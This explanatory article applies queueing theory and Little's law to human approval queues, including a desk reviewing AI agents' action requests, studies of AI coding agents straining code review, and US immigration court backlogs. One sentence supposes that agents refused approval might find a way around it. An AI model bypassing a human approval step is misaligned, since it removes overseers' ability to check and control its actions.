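# When "humans are too slow" means too few reviewers: telling backlog delay from real deadlines

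## What a review queue is and what "too slow" can mean

A review queue is a line of cases waiting for a person to decide them, such as visa applications, fraud alerts at a bank, or code changes that need a second programmer's approval. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, add to such queues when they stop to ask permission before certain actions. Late answers can mean that humans decide too slowly, as the people waiting tend to conclude, but queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, offers other explanations. Telling these explanations apart requires a few precisely defined quantities.

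Suppose AI agents send an approval desk 400 requests per working day, for example to make a payment or delete a folder. The desk has six reviewers. Each has 360 usable minutes a day after breaks, meetings and other duties, and a request takes 6 minutes to judge. The agents' users complain that approval takes a week.

| Term | Meaning | At the approval desk |
|---|---|---|
| Case | one item that needs a decision | one request from an agent |
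| Arrival rate (λ) | number of new cases per unit of time | 400 a day |
| Handling time | time a reviewer actually spends working on one case | 6 minutes |
| Waiting time | time a case spends with nobody working on it | not yet measured |
| Turnaround time | waiting time plus handling time | a week, by the users' account |
| Capacity | number of cases all reviewers together can finish per unit of time | 360 a day |
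| Utilization (ρ) | arrival rate divided by capacity | 1.11 |
| Backlog | cases that have arrived and that nobody has decided yet | not yet counted |

The capacity follows from the staffing. Six reviewers with 360 minutes each have 2,160 minutes a day between them, and at 6 minutes a request that is enough for 360 requests. (The number 360 turns up twice only because there happen to be six reviewers and six minutes.) Utilization is then

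ρ = 400 / 360 ≈ 1.11.

One gets the same figure by counting minutes: 400 requests bring 2,400 minutes of work to a desk that has 2,160.

The utilization in the table can exceed 1 because it compares the work that arrives with the work that the desk could do. In computing, utilization usually means the share of time for which a machine is busy, which can never exceed 1. TU Delft's lecture slides *Operational laws* define it this way, as busy time divided by the length of the observation period. When the table's ratio is at or above 1, the desk is overloaded and the queue has no stable length. When the ratio is below 1 and the reviewers eventually decide every case, the two meanings give the same number in the long run.

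Users and reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a review desk is slow because they see different quantities. A user sees only turnaround time, from sending a request to getting an answer, while a reviewer sees handling time. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each request has good reason to think the desk is quick, even when a user who has waited a week for one of those requests has good reason to think it is slow.

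Queueing theory grew out of a similar problem. In the early twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls by hand, and Fr. Johannsen, managing director of the Copenhagen Telephone Company, realized that the company had not sized its manual switches correctly (Stordahl, 2007). The mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang joined the company in 1908 to apply probability to such problems and published his first paper on them in 1909. In 1917 he published a formula for lost calls and waiting times, which telephone companies in many countries soon adopted, according to the biography *Agner Krarup Erlang* in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive.

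### Little's law

Erlang's formulas depend on assumptions about how calls arrive and how long they last. A later result needs almost none, and it is the most useful single equation for anyone who has to examine a review queue:

L = λW.

Here L is the average number of cases in the system, λ is the arrival rate and W is the average time a case spends in the system. John Little published a general proof in 1961, but people had relied on the relation before then. According to Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, Alan Cobham assumed it in a 1954 article on priority queues, and Philip Morse, who had proved it for one kind of queue in a 1958 book, invited his readers to look for situations where it failed.

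Little calls W "waiting time", but his W runs from arrival to departure, so it includes service time and is the turnaround time in the table. Computer engineers call the same quantity "response time" or "latency", and factory managers call it "flow time" or "cycle time". L is the average backlog, if the backlog includes cases that reviewers have open as well as those nobody has started.

One of Little and Graves's examples is close to a review queue. A student receives about 50 e-mails a day that need a reply. She removes each message from her inbox once she has answered it, and over a semester the inbox has held between 100 and 200 messages, 150 on average. So L is 150, λ is 50 a day, and

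W = L / λ = 150 / 50 = 3 days.

A message waits three days for its answer on average, and you can calculate this without timing any messages. Little's law relates the average backlog, the arrival rate and the average wait, so any two of them give the third. The law is usually attractive because counting a backlog is easy, while following every case from start to finish often isn't.

A small case shows why the equation holds. Suppose a desk opens with no requests, receives four within an hour, and decides all four by the end of that hour. The requests stay open for 10, 12, 20 and 30 minutes, which add up to 72 minutes, so the average turnaround is 18 minutes. Counting the open requests in each minute of the hour and adding up the counts also gives 72, because each minute that a request is open is counted exactly once. The average number of open requests is therefore 72 / 60 = 1.2. Multiplying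 the arrival rate, 4 requests in 60 minutes, by the average turnaround of 18 minutes also gives 1.2.

With N cases, a period of length T and a total of A for the bars, the argument takes one line:

λW = (N / T) × (A / N) = A / T = L.

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives the physical reason that queue length and waiting time are linked. Each customer counted in the line is also accumulating waiting time, so adding up the number in line over time gives the same total as adding up the customers' waits.

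Nothing in this argument is about chance. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026), which sets out the proof with bars, makes the point that it is pure geometry and needs no probability distribution at all. The requests may come in bursts or at even intervals, and some may take a minute and others an afternoon. Little and Graves add that it makes no difference how many servers there are, whether they share one queue or keep separate ones, or in what order they take the cases. A desk that always took the newest request first would satisfy the equation just as well as one that took the oldest. (A change of order may alter the average turnaround. If it does, the average backlog changes in the same proportion.)

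The law does require a way to handle cases that are still open when the record starts or ends. In the example, the desk was empty at both points. Little and Graves show that the law is then exact even if the system is never steady, as in a supermarket that opens and closes empty every day and fills up unevenly in between. Their only other condition is that every customer who enters eventually leaves. An approval desk's records can easily break that condition. If an agent withdraws a request and the software deletes the entry, the case is counted as an arrival but never as a departure.

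But most review queues are never empty, so the records for any period cover only part of the time spent on some cases, those that arrived before it began or were still open when it ended. Over a long enough period, these partial cases become a negligible share of the total, provided that the arrival rate and the average time in the system both settle down to finite values, as the law assumes. A practical check is whether about as many cases leave as arrive. The approval desk fails this check because it receives 400 requests a day and can decide at most 360, so dividing its backlog by 400 would not give the turnaround that its users get. Little also proves a version of the law that is exact for any finite window, even if the queue is never empty, but its W counts only time inside the window, which is less than the full time to a decision for a request still open when the window closes.

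The law can mislead even when the backlog is steady. Little and Graves imagine a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells and replaces two a week. The law seems to imply that a doll stays for 50 weeks. But one doll in ten arrives with a mauve hat, which customers dislike so much that the shop sells only about one such doll every two years. After five years, mauve-hatted dolls make up roughly half the stock. By then, 50 weeks is too long an estimate for the dolls that do sell and meaningless for the mauve ones, which just get older. Similarly, if reviewers kept passing over some awkward kind of request, their backlog might stay the same size from month to month while the cases in it got older.

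One way around this is to apply the law to one group at a time. It holds for any identifiable class of cases, using that class's own arrival rate, backlog and turnaround, so payment requests and deletion requests can have separate figures. For a queue that is never empty, Little and Graves suggest marking a batch of new items and following it until the last one has left, ignoring earlier items. The number of batch items in the queue starts and ends at zero, so the law is exact for the batch.

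L = λW is a theorem, so there is no point in collecting data to test it. If the three quantities measured at a desk do not agree, either a count is wrong or one of the theorem's conditions fails, and both are worth knowing. The law also does not show what causes a delay. A three-day turnaround could mean three days of solid work on every case, or a few minutes of work and three days of waiting.

### Three complaints in one

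"Approval takes a week" describes turnaround time. It doesn't specify the handling time, the waiting time or the deadline. People who call a desk too slow may mean any of these, and what would help them depends on which one they mean.

People who say humans are too slow may mean that each decision takes a long time. If a reviewer gets a request to change a database's settings with no explanation of what the agent is trying to achieve, they may need an hour to work out the purpose before they can judge the request. The problem is handling time, which can be reduced by including the purpose in the request, improving lookup tools, narrowing the question or choosing a reviewer who knows the system, but not by hiring a second reviewer.

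They may instead mean that cases wait a long time. The judgment takes six minutes, but the request sits for days before anyone starts on it. The wait depends on how the arrival rate compares with capacity, so the remedy is more reviewers or fewer requests. Making the judgment easier is less direct but still helps, because capacity depends on handling time. If the six reviewers needed 5 minutes per request instead of 6, they could finish 432 a day instead of 360. But telling reviewers to hurry is a poor way to save that minute if they would have used it to notice that the payment was going to the wrong account.

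Finally, "too slow" can mean that the answer came after a deadline, a time after which a decision loses its value or some specific harm occurs. Whether a wait is too long then depends on the request. If an agent asks at 11:30 for permission to buy a train ticket at a fare that expires at noon, an approval at 12:10 is useless, even though the review took only forty minutes. A request to delete old log files can wait a week without harm. The average wait across both requests would not show that the first one missed its deadline.

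The first question for this complaint is whether the deadline could have been avoided or moved. The agent might have been able to ask in the morning, or the railway might have held the fare. If the deadline stands, the next step is to compare it with the human minimum, the shortest turnaround a person could achieve with no queue, including the time it takes to reach that person. With a reviewer on duty and 6 minutes of handling time, half an hour is enough for the train ticket, and the desk could meet the deadline by taking that request ahead of others. A deadline shorter than the human minimum is a latency constraint, which no number of reviewers can meet.

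## Measuring how much of the delay is waiting and how much is work

The approval desk's users wait a week for a decision that takes a reviewer six minutes. The desk is open from 9:00 to 16:40 with an hour off for lunch, which leaves 400 minutes a day, including 40 for meetings and other duties. A five-day week has 2,000 minutes, and six minutes of work is 0.3% of that. To find out what fills the rest, the desk has to record more than the start and end of each case.

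### Which times to record

The desk needs to record when a request arrives, when a reviewer first starts work on it, when each pause begins and ends, and when the decision goes out. It also needs to record the reason for each pause, because a request can pause while reviewers are busy with other requests or while they wait for the applicant to answer a question. Software that stores only a request's current status loses most of this, because each new status overwrites the last.

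For example, a payment request arrives on Monday at 10:00 without an account number. A reviewer opens it on Wednesday at 14:00, notices the gap within two minutes and asks the user for the number. The user replies on Thursday at 11:00, and the request goes back into the queue. A reviewer opens it again the next Monday at 9:56 and approves it four minutes later.

| Interval | What was happening | Minutes by the clock | Minutes with the desk open |
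|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 to Wednesday 14:00 | waiting for a reviewer | 3,120 | 980 |
| Wednesday 14:00 to 14:02 | handling | 2 | 2 |
| Wednesday 14:02 to Thursday 11:00 | waiting for the applicant | 1,258 | 278 |
| Thursday 11:00 to Monday 9:56 | waiting for a reviewer | 5,696 | 736 |
| Monday 9:56 to 10:00 | handling | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 10,080 | 2,000 |

Of the 2,000 open minutes, the request spent 1,716 (86%) waiting for a reviewer and 278 (14%) waiting for the applicant. The missing account number added 1,014 minutes, about half of the open time, because the request had to wait for the applicant's reply and then queue for a reviewer again. A payment request form that required an account number would have saved all of that time without extra reviewers.

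The desk was closed for 8,080 of the 10,080 minutes, or 80%, but closed hours mostly lengthen a wait that already exists. A complete request that arrives on Monday at 10:00, when a reviewer is free, is answered by 10:06. Spreading the same reviewer hours around the clock would not let the desk finish more requests. Closed hours cause a delay of their own when a request arrives during them. An agent that asks for permission at 2:00 in the morning waits seven hours for the desk to open, even if the queue is empty. Those seven hours count toward the human minimum because they are part of the time it takes to reach a person.

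Handling time is the hardest of these quantities to get from a log. Software can record when a reviewer opened and closed a request, but the reviewer may have gone to a meeting in between. One check is to add up the recorded handling time for a day. The six reviewers together have 2,160 usable minutes, so a total of 5,000 means that the log includes time when requests were open but nobody was working on them. Watching a reviewer handle a few dozen requests gives a better figure.

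A review desk that keeps no timestamps can still calculate an upper limit on the share of delay that is work. Six reviewers who each handle one request at a time can work on at most six requests at once. If the backlog averages 1,800 requests during opening hours, work makes up at most about 0.3% (6/1,800) of the time requests spend at the desk during those hours. This limit holds even when the backlog is growing, because it covers only time within the observed period.

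*Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, a post by the blogger apenwarr (2026), passes on a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. In the post's examples, a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes five hours once a colleague has to review it. Work that needs a design approved first takes about a week, and work that has to get onto another team's calendar takes a quarter of a year. These are elapsed times, and apenwarr attributes almost all of the increase to waiting. The rule is an opinion drawn from experience, and apenwarr knows of no theoretical basis for it. The approval desk gives a reason to doubt that the factor is constant, since it has a single layer and six minutes of work there take 2,000 minutes. The wait at each layer depends on the queue there, and the waits add up, so the total grows tenfold with each layer only if each queue is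 much longer than the one before.

### Timing the expedited cases

Most queues let a few cases jump ahead. If these expedited cases go through the same process as the others, their turnaround approximates the minimum time people need to decide. For example, if a manager brings an urgent payment to a reviewer's desk and has an answer 20 minutes later, people can decide that kind of request in 20 minutes. This estimate is usually a little high, because even an expedited request may have to wait for a reviewer to finish the one already open.

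Suppose the desk's last 30 expedited requests took 20 minutes each, counting only the time the desk was open, while ordinary requests took 2,000. Moving to the front of the queue then removes 99% of the delay, so slow human judgment can explain at most the remaining 1%.

The comparison is fair only if the expedited requests resemble the rest. Managers may expedite requests that are simple and complete, or take them to the most experienced reviewer, and a reviewer may skip a check while a manager is waiting. It is better to draw 20 ordinary requests at random, send them to the front, and compare their handling times and approval rates with those of requests that waited. This does little harm, because the six reviewers together finish 360 requests in a 400-minute day, so each expedited request delays those behind it by only about a minute. If the desk expedited every request, the queue would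 re-form.

Sometimes expedited cases are slow too. If they take four days, the delay comes from something that priority doesn't shorten, and the timestamps will show whether that is, for example, a laboratory test, a committee that meets once a week, or an applicant who is slow to reply.

### Averages that mislead

The easiest average to compute covers the cases that the desk has closed, and so it leaves out the ones that are still waiting. Suppose ten requests arrive on the same day. Reviewers decide eight of them after one day, and two are still open after 30. The closed cases average one day. All ten together average at least

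(8 × 1 + 2 × 30) / 10 = 6.8 days,

and that figure rises for as long as the two stay open. The average for closed cases can even get worse as the service gets better: in the month when reviewers finally deal with the two old requests, their long waits enter the figures for the first time. A desk can avoid both problems by following everything that arrived in a given week and reporting what share is still undecided after, say, 5 days and 30 days.

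Another common mistake is to take the age of the pending cases for the wait of the finished ones. If every request takes exactly ten days, the ones in the queue range from brand new to almost ten days old, and their average age is five days, half the real turnaround. The error can also go the other way. Suppose that ten requests arrive each day, nine of which take one day while the tenth takes 91. The average turnaround is again ten days. But the slow requests pile up, so that about 91 of them are open at any time beside nine quick ones, and the average age of the pending requests is about 41 days. For a queue that is steady in the long run,

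average age = (average of T²) / (2 × average of T),

where T is the turnaround of a case. Squaring gives the slow cases their extra weight. Pending age is still worth reporting, since it is the only one of these figures that brings the forgotten cases to light, but it needs its own label.

Batching distorts the records in a different way. If a reviewer opens 30 requests at 9:00 and submits all the decisions at noon, the log records 180 minutes of handling for each request, or 5,400 minutes in total. The reviewer actually spent 180 minutes on the whole batch, an average of six per request. Batching also causes real waiting unrelated to a shortage of reviewers. If a committee decides every case at a weekly meeting, a case that arrives at a random moment waits three and a half days on average, however few cases there are. Adding a second weekly meeting would shorten that wait, but adding members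 would not.

Some desks stop the clock when they return a case to the applicant and start a new one when it comes back. Suppose a request waits three days, goes back for a correction that takes the user one day, and waits another three days for approval. The user has waited seven days, but the desk's report shows two arrivals that took three days each. This gives reviewers a reason to return a request just before it misses a target. A desk can reasonably keep a separate count of the days for which it was responsible, as long as the turnaround clock runs from the first arrival to the final decision and each case keeps the same case number throughout.

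### A case where waiting and work both grew

A colleague usually has to approve a programmer's change before it goes into a product. Programmers submit changes for approval in bundles called pull requests. AI coding agents can write these changes quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happens to the rest of the process when firms adopt such agents.

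Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software lets firms track their engineering teams' work. The August 4, 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It combines staff records, code submissions, calendars and data on the use of three AI coding tools with records from issue trackers such as Jira, where firms list tasks. This lets the researchers follow work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

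They use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms which adopt agents in March go from 100 pull requests a month to 130, while firms that have not adopted them go from 100 to 110. A before-and-after comparison would put the agents' effect at 30 extra pull requests a month. Difference-in-differences subtracts the increase of 10 at the firms without agents, which leaves an estimated effect of 20. The design is "staggered" because firms adopted agents at different times, so late adopters can serve as a comparison for early ones.

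The method assumes that without agents the two groups would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because buying such a tool involves security checks, legal approval and trials, and the time these take depends little on how fast a firm is growing. A firm that rushed its purchase because it expected a busy year would be an exception.

Without a comparison group, researchers can wrongly attribute changes in code review to AI agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development.

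In the August version, adopting agents raises lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Firms resolve a Jira issue once its code is in use, and the number of resolved issues rises only slightly. That increase is not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out one of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no sign that issues had become bigger. They place the bottleneck in code review, where reviewers take longer, leave more comments and send more changes back for revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on this version, reviewers sent back 13% of pull requests before adoption and about 25% after.

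Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, 2026. The revised figures given here come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay by a software writer who had to correct his earlier claims because of the revision. The August review figures come from Rinnan (2026), *KI avslører flaskehalsene i utviklingsarbeidet*, an opinion piece by a Norwegian AI adviser.

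| | August version | November version, as reported by Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% (Rinnan) | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
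| Wait for a reviewer | no separate figure | +59.9% |
| Active review | no separate figure | +58.5% |
| Comments | +35% (Rinnan) | +38.6% |

The later version reports a 13.7% rise in finished work, just above the 12% rise that the earlier version rules out. "No more finished work" is therefore too strong a summary of the newer data, but "much less extra finished work than extra code" fits both versions.

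The split between waiting and work in the November figures is the most useful part for anyone diagnosing a queue. Rinnan describes the 49% in the August version as time spent on review, which could mean work, waiting or both. In the November figures, waiting and work grew by almost the same proportion, so waiting's share of the turnaround barely changed. A firm that tracked only that share would have missed the increase in both.

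The wait and the active review may not account for all of the time from submission to approval. If they did, its rise would have to lie between 58.5% and 59.9%, but Woodruff gives 56.1%. Either a third component grew more slowly, or the three estimates rest on somewhat different sets of pull requests. "Active review" also seems to run from when a reviewer turns up until approval. If so, it includes the time the programmer spends on fixes and is longer than handling time in the strict sense.

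A longer turnaround is not by itself evidence of too few reviewers, because the wait also depends on how much work each case takes. If requests at the approval desk became so unclear that each took 9 minutes to judge, the six reviewers could finish 240 a day, down from 360. The queue would grow faster even with the same staff and the same number of requests arriving. A manager who looked only at the turnaround might hire more reviewers when asking for clearer requests could have helped as much.

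Something of this kind may have happened at the firms in the study. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. Stricter rules could have a similar effect. According to Woodruff, one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described a new requirement, introduced after outages, for senior approval of AI-written code. Larger changes could be another cause, but the evidence on size conflicts. In LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, which uses the software company's own data, the largest quarter of AI-assisted pull requests have more than 400 lines each, compared with 157 for unassisted ones. Pipeline Mag reports no significant change in size at Chen and Stratton's firms.

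Reviewers' preferences may matter too. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that also draws on LinearB's data, reports that agents' pull requests wait 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to pick them up, compared with 201 minutes for unassisted ones. A shortage of reviewers would delay both kinds if they shared a queue. So either reviewers put off reviewing agents' work, or agents are most active in teams that are already busy.

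Other data show a similar gap between code and finished products but do not locate the cause. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that AI tools raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%, and it attributes the drop to human bottlenecks. But several stages follow the writing of code, including submitting changes for review, merging them into a project and releasing the result (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Timestamps are needed to tell whether work was waiting for a reviewer, going back for repairs or failing to find users, because totals for each stage cannot show this.

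Firms responded to the heavier load. By Woodruff's account, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. Waits still grew, possibly because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Woodruff concludes that firms cannot fix the bottleneck by hiring, but the figure doesn't establish that, because other people might have been able to learn the code. The figure does mean that a pull request may be waiting for one of two or three particular people while dozens of other engineers are free. A log should therefore also record who was qualified to take each case, since counting all reviewers can greatly overstate how many could have shortened a given wait.

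## Comparing arrivals with reviewer capacity

At the approval desk, how long a request waits for a reviewer depends on how many others are ahead of it.

If 400 requests arrive in a day and reviewers decide 360, the backlog grows by 40. Write B₀ for the backlog at the start and c for capacity. After t days the backlog is

B(t) = B₀ + (λ − c)t.

A desk that starts with an empty queue has 400 requests waiting after ten days and 2,000 after 50. If reviewers take requests in order of arrival, a request that comes in on day 50 has to wait until they have dealt with those 2,000:

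wait = backlog / capacity = 2,000 / 360 ≈ 5.6 working days.

The divisor is capacity because requests that arrive later join the line behind this one and do not delay it. For a desk that started empty, the two formulas combine into

wait = (ρ − 1)t.

At the approval desk, ρ − 1 is one ninth, so each day of overload adds a ninth of a day to the wait. The five-day wait that users complain about would take 45 working days to build up. If requests arrived at twice the desk's capacity, the same wait would build up in five days. So you can't tell from the wait alone whether the desk has been slightly short of capacity for months or had a surge of requests that ended yesterday.

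Suppose a better request form cuts handling time from 6 minutes to 5.4. Capacity rises to 2,160 / 5.4 = 400 requests a day, and utilization falls to 1. Reviewers can now keep up with new requests, but they have no spare time to reduce the backlog of 2,000. A new request waits 2,000 / 400 = 5 days instead of 5.6, and the wait stays at 5 days for later requests.

Even a desk that starts with an empty queue cannot keep it short at a utilization of 1, because arrivals vary. Say 420 requests arrive one day and 380 the next. The reviewers carry 20 over and clear them on the quiet day. If the quiet day comes first, they run out of work, and they cannot save the idle time for the busy day, so 20 requests are left over. Unfinished work carries forward and unused time does not. If daily arrivals vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, the average backlog after n days is roughly 0.8 × 20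 × √n, or about 160 after 100 days and 320 after 400. It grows ever more slowly but never settles. (Random variation also causes waits when utilization is somewhat below 1.)

To work off a backlog, the desk needs capacity to spare:

clearance time = backlog / (c − λ).

At 5 minutes per request, the desk could decide 432 requests a day, 32 more than arrive. Clearing the backlog of 2,000 requests would then take 2,000 / 32 = 62.5 days, which is longer than the backlog took to build up.

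### Reading a cumulative chart

A chart with two lines shows arrivals, completions and the backlog together. One line counts every request that has arrived since the start, and the other counts every request that reviewers have decided. At the approval desk, the arrivals line rises by 400 a day and the completions line by 360, so on day 50 they reach 20,000 and 18,000. The backlog is the vertical gap between them, 2,000 requests.

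If reviewers take requests in order, the horizontal gap between the arrivals line and the completions line is the waiting time. The arrivals line reached 18,000 on day 45 and the completions line reaches it on day 50, so the request decided at the end of day 50 has waited five days. Request number 20,000 arrives at that moment and will wait 5.6 days, because the completions line won't reach 20,000 until day 55.6. In a growing queue, waiting times for finished cases therefore understate the wait new applicants face.

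The slopes help to show why the backlog is growing. A surge in requests makes the arrivals line steeper, while a loss of reviewers makes the completions line flatter. A chart of the backlog alone would look the same in both cases. If the desk already has a backlog when counting begins, the arrivals line should start at the size of that backlog instead of zero.

### Estimating real capacity

The figure of 360 requests a day allows for meetings but assumes that all six reviewers come in every day. Suppose each is away one working day in ten for holidays, illness or training. On average 5.4 are then present, with 1,944 usable minutes between them. Suppose also that one request in ten comes back after a correction and takes another three minutes. The average request then needs 6.3 minutes, and the desk can finish

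1,944 / 6.3 ≈ 309 a day.

Real capacity is 14% lower than the manager thought, but the backlog grows by 91 a day instead of 40. A small error in estimating capacity has such a large effect because the shortfall is the difference between two much larger numbers, arrivals and capacity.

A new reviewer also adds less capacity at first than an experienced one. Arthur (2026), in *Trump II Boosts Immigration Judge Hiring to Alleviate the 'Chokepoint' in Our Immigration System*, recalls that when he became a US immigration judge, his first dockets had about half as many cases as his experienced colleagues', even though he had already worked in immigration law for more than 14 years. Training new reviewers takes up their trainers' time as well.

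A good way to check such estimates is to count the cases reviewers finish over several weeks in which the queue never empties. Because reviewers always have a next case, the count equals their capacity at their current pace. If they sometimes run out of work, completions only match arrivals, and the count understates their capacity.

### Why real backlogs stop growing

Few overloaded queues grow as long as the textbook formula predicts, because people react to the wait. Under that formula the queue grows without bound, so the desk's backlog, adding 40 requests a day, would pass 10,000 in about a year of working days.

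Some applicants give up. Suppose users withdraw 2% of the waiting requests each day. Once 2,000 are waiting, that comes to 40 withdrawals a day, which is exactly the number by which arrivals exceed decisions, and the backlog levels off:

steady backlog = (λ − c) / share withdrawn per day = 40 / 0.02 = 2,000.

Users withdraw one request in ten before it gets a decision, but a manager who sees a level backlog may still conclude that the desk has enough reviewers. The withdrawn requests may be important, since users may withdraw the ones that could not wait.

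The desk could instead accept only 360 requests a day. This holds the backlog steady, but the agents that made the other 40 requests have to drop their tasks or find a way around the approval. Reviewers may also hurry and skip checks, which can stop the backlog from growing but lets more mistakes through.

### The US immigration courts

Judges in US immigration courts decide whether the government may deport someone or that person may stay, for example as a refugee. A case begins when the Department of Homeland Security files a charge. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department, runs the courts and publishes their caseload by fiscal year, which ends on September 30.

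The 2015 figures below come from EOIR's *Pending Cases, New Cases, and Total Completions* (2025). Those for 2017 to 2025 come mostly from EOIR's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Justification* (2026), where the pending-case totals are somewhat higher. The number of judges in 2015 is calculated from the averages in USAFacts' *Are immigration judges keeping up with rising caseloads?*, and the number for 2026 comes from EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026). *Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog* (Soto, 2026) reports the government's completions and pending cases for 2026, and Arthur gives the filings for the first half of that year.

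| Fiscal year | New cases | Completions | New cases per completion | Judges at year's end | Pending at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 193,000 | 143,638 | 1.34 | about 254 | 658,871 |
| 2017 | 295,259 | 163,073 | 1.81 | 338 | 975,952 |
| 2019 | 547,236 | 277,076 | 1.98 | 442 | 1,391,335 |
| 2021 | 244,264 | 115,964 | 2.11 | 559 | 1,694,212 |
| 2022 | 707,526 | 314,809 | 2.25 | 634 | 2,105,291 |
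| 2023 | 1,206,108 | 526,714 | 2.29 | 734 | 2,811,683 |
| 2024 | 1,783,911 | 704,829 | 2.53 | 735 | 3,925,499 |
| 2025 | 562,370 | 797,496 | 0.71 | 634 | 3,724,547 |
| 2026 | about 238,000 in first half | 973,669 | about 0.6 in first half | 753 | 3,300,793 (October 22) |

The courts always had cases waiting, so completions are a fair measure of their capacity, and the fourth column is their utilization.

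The overload began well before the surge at the border. EOIR's *New Cases and Total Completions* (2025) shows more new cases than completions in every year from 2009 to 2024. Between 2011 and 2014, filings changed little, but completions fell from 219,132 to 141,671 a year. USAFacts notes that the Justice Department had frozen hiring in those years.

Adding judges did not always increase capacity. In fiscal 2021 filings fell by a third and the number of judges rose from 517 to 559, but the backlog grew because completions halved. The pandemic probably caused the drop in completions, and EOIR's *Workload and Adjudication Statistics* (2026) notes that it may have affected the figures for fiscal 2020 and 2021. Judges also depend on clerks and legal assistants. According to the budget request, EOIR could not hire enough support staff for the judges it added between 2021 and 2024.

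The backlog formula fits the courts fairly well. The courts had 658,871 pending cases in 2015. Adding the 5.70 million that arrived over the next nine years and subtracting the 2.67 million completions gives 3.68 million. The same EOIR table lists 3.88 million at the end of fiscal 2024, about 5% more. Reopened cases probably explain part of the gap, because the table counts each one as a single arrival but adds a second completion when a judge decides it again. Judges can also take a case off the docket for a time without deciding it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* notes that EOIR does not count these administrative closures as completions.

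### Why the backlog fell

In fiscal 2025, new cases fell by 1.22 million from the year before, while completions rose by about 93,000. The drop in filings accounted for 93% of the backlog's swing from growth to decline. If filings had stayed at their 2024 level, the backlog would have grown by nearly a million cases despite record completions in 2025. The drop in filings was large enough to shrink the backlog even without the rise in completions. A senior Justice Department official told The Washington Times (2025) that "the real change has been the drop in new cases". Roll Call's *Immigration court backlog subsides in second Trump administration* (2025) links the decline to the administration's restrictions on entry and asylum.

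The number of judges was falling at the time. The administration fired some, others resigned or retired, and by December 2025 only 557 permanent judges remained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026). *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges than it did a year ago* (Mathur and Bustillo, 2026) reports that the courts also lost more than 400 legal assistants, attorney advisers and administrative specialists. In the last quarter of 2025 the courts completed about 61,700 cases a month, fewer than the monthly average for the year before, but only about 40,700 arrived each month, so the backlog kept shrinking.

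The number of judges still matters. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that asylum decisions dropped to 8,800 in November and December 2025 after the firings, then rose above 14,000 in March and June 2026 as new judges arrived. By September 2026 the courts had 753 permanent judges, more than at the 2024 peak, as well as 36 temporary ones. Completions for the full year rose by 22%, so higher output did much more to reduce the backlog in 2026 than in 2025.

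EOIR's budget request says that judges completed 31% more cases each in fiscal 2025. Dividing each year's completions by the number of judges at the end of that year gives almost exactly the same increase. But this method counts the cases decided by judges who left during 2025 without counting those judges. Dividing instead by the average of the number of judges at the start and end of each year gives a rise of about 21%.

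### How long the backlog would take to clear

TRAC (2026), a nonprofit research project that works from the courts' case-by-case records, counts fewer pending cases and more completed ones than the government does.

| | Government's count | TRAC's count |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | 3,300,793 on October 22, 2026 | 3,037,800 on September 30, 2026 |
| Completions in fiscal 2026 | 973,669 | 1,005,703 |
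| Decline per year | about 400,000 | about 445,000 |
| Clearance time at that rate | 8.3 years | 6.8 years |
| Wait for a new case, in order of arrival | 3.4 years | 3.0 years |

The decline in the government's column is the fall in pending cases since September 2025, scaled to a year. The decline in TRAC's column is completions minus the 560,433 new cases TRAC recorded.

Mixing the two counts would exaggerate the fall in the backlog. Since the end of fiscal 2024, the backlog has fallen by about 625,000 cases on the government's count and about 660,000 on TRAC's, but subtracting TRAC's latest figure from the government's peak would give nearly 890,000. The government's own announcements are also hard to reconcile. EOIR (2025) put the backlog at more than 4.18 million in January 2025, and EOIR (2026) reported a cut of over 678,000 since then. That would leave about 3.5 million cases, about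 200,000 more than Soto reports. EOIR warns that its statistics change as staff update the database, which may explain the gap.

The clearance time is sensitive to recent rates. In September 2026 alone, TRAC's count fell by about 55,000, and at that pace the courts would need only 4.6 years to clear the backlog. But filings are rising again, from 31,000 new cases in June 2025 to 52,000 in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Removal Orders Jump While Immigration Court Closures Top 100,000 in June 2026* (2026).

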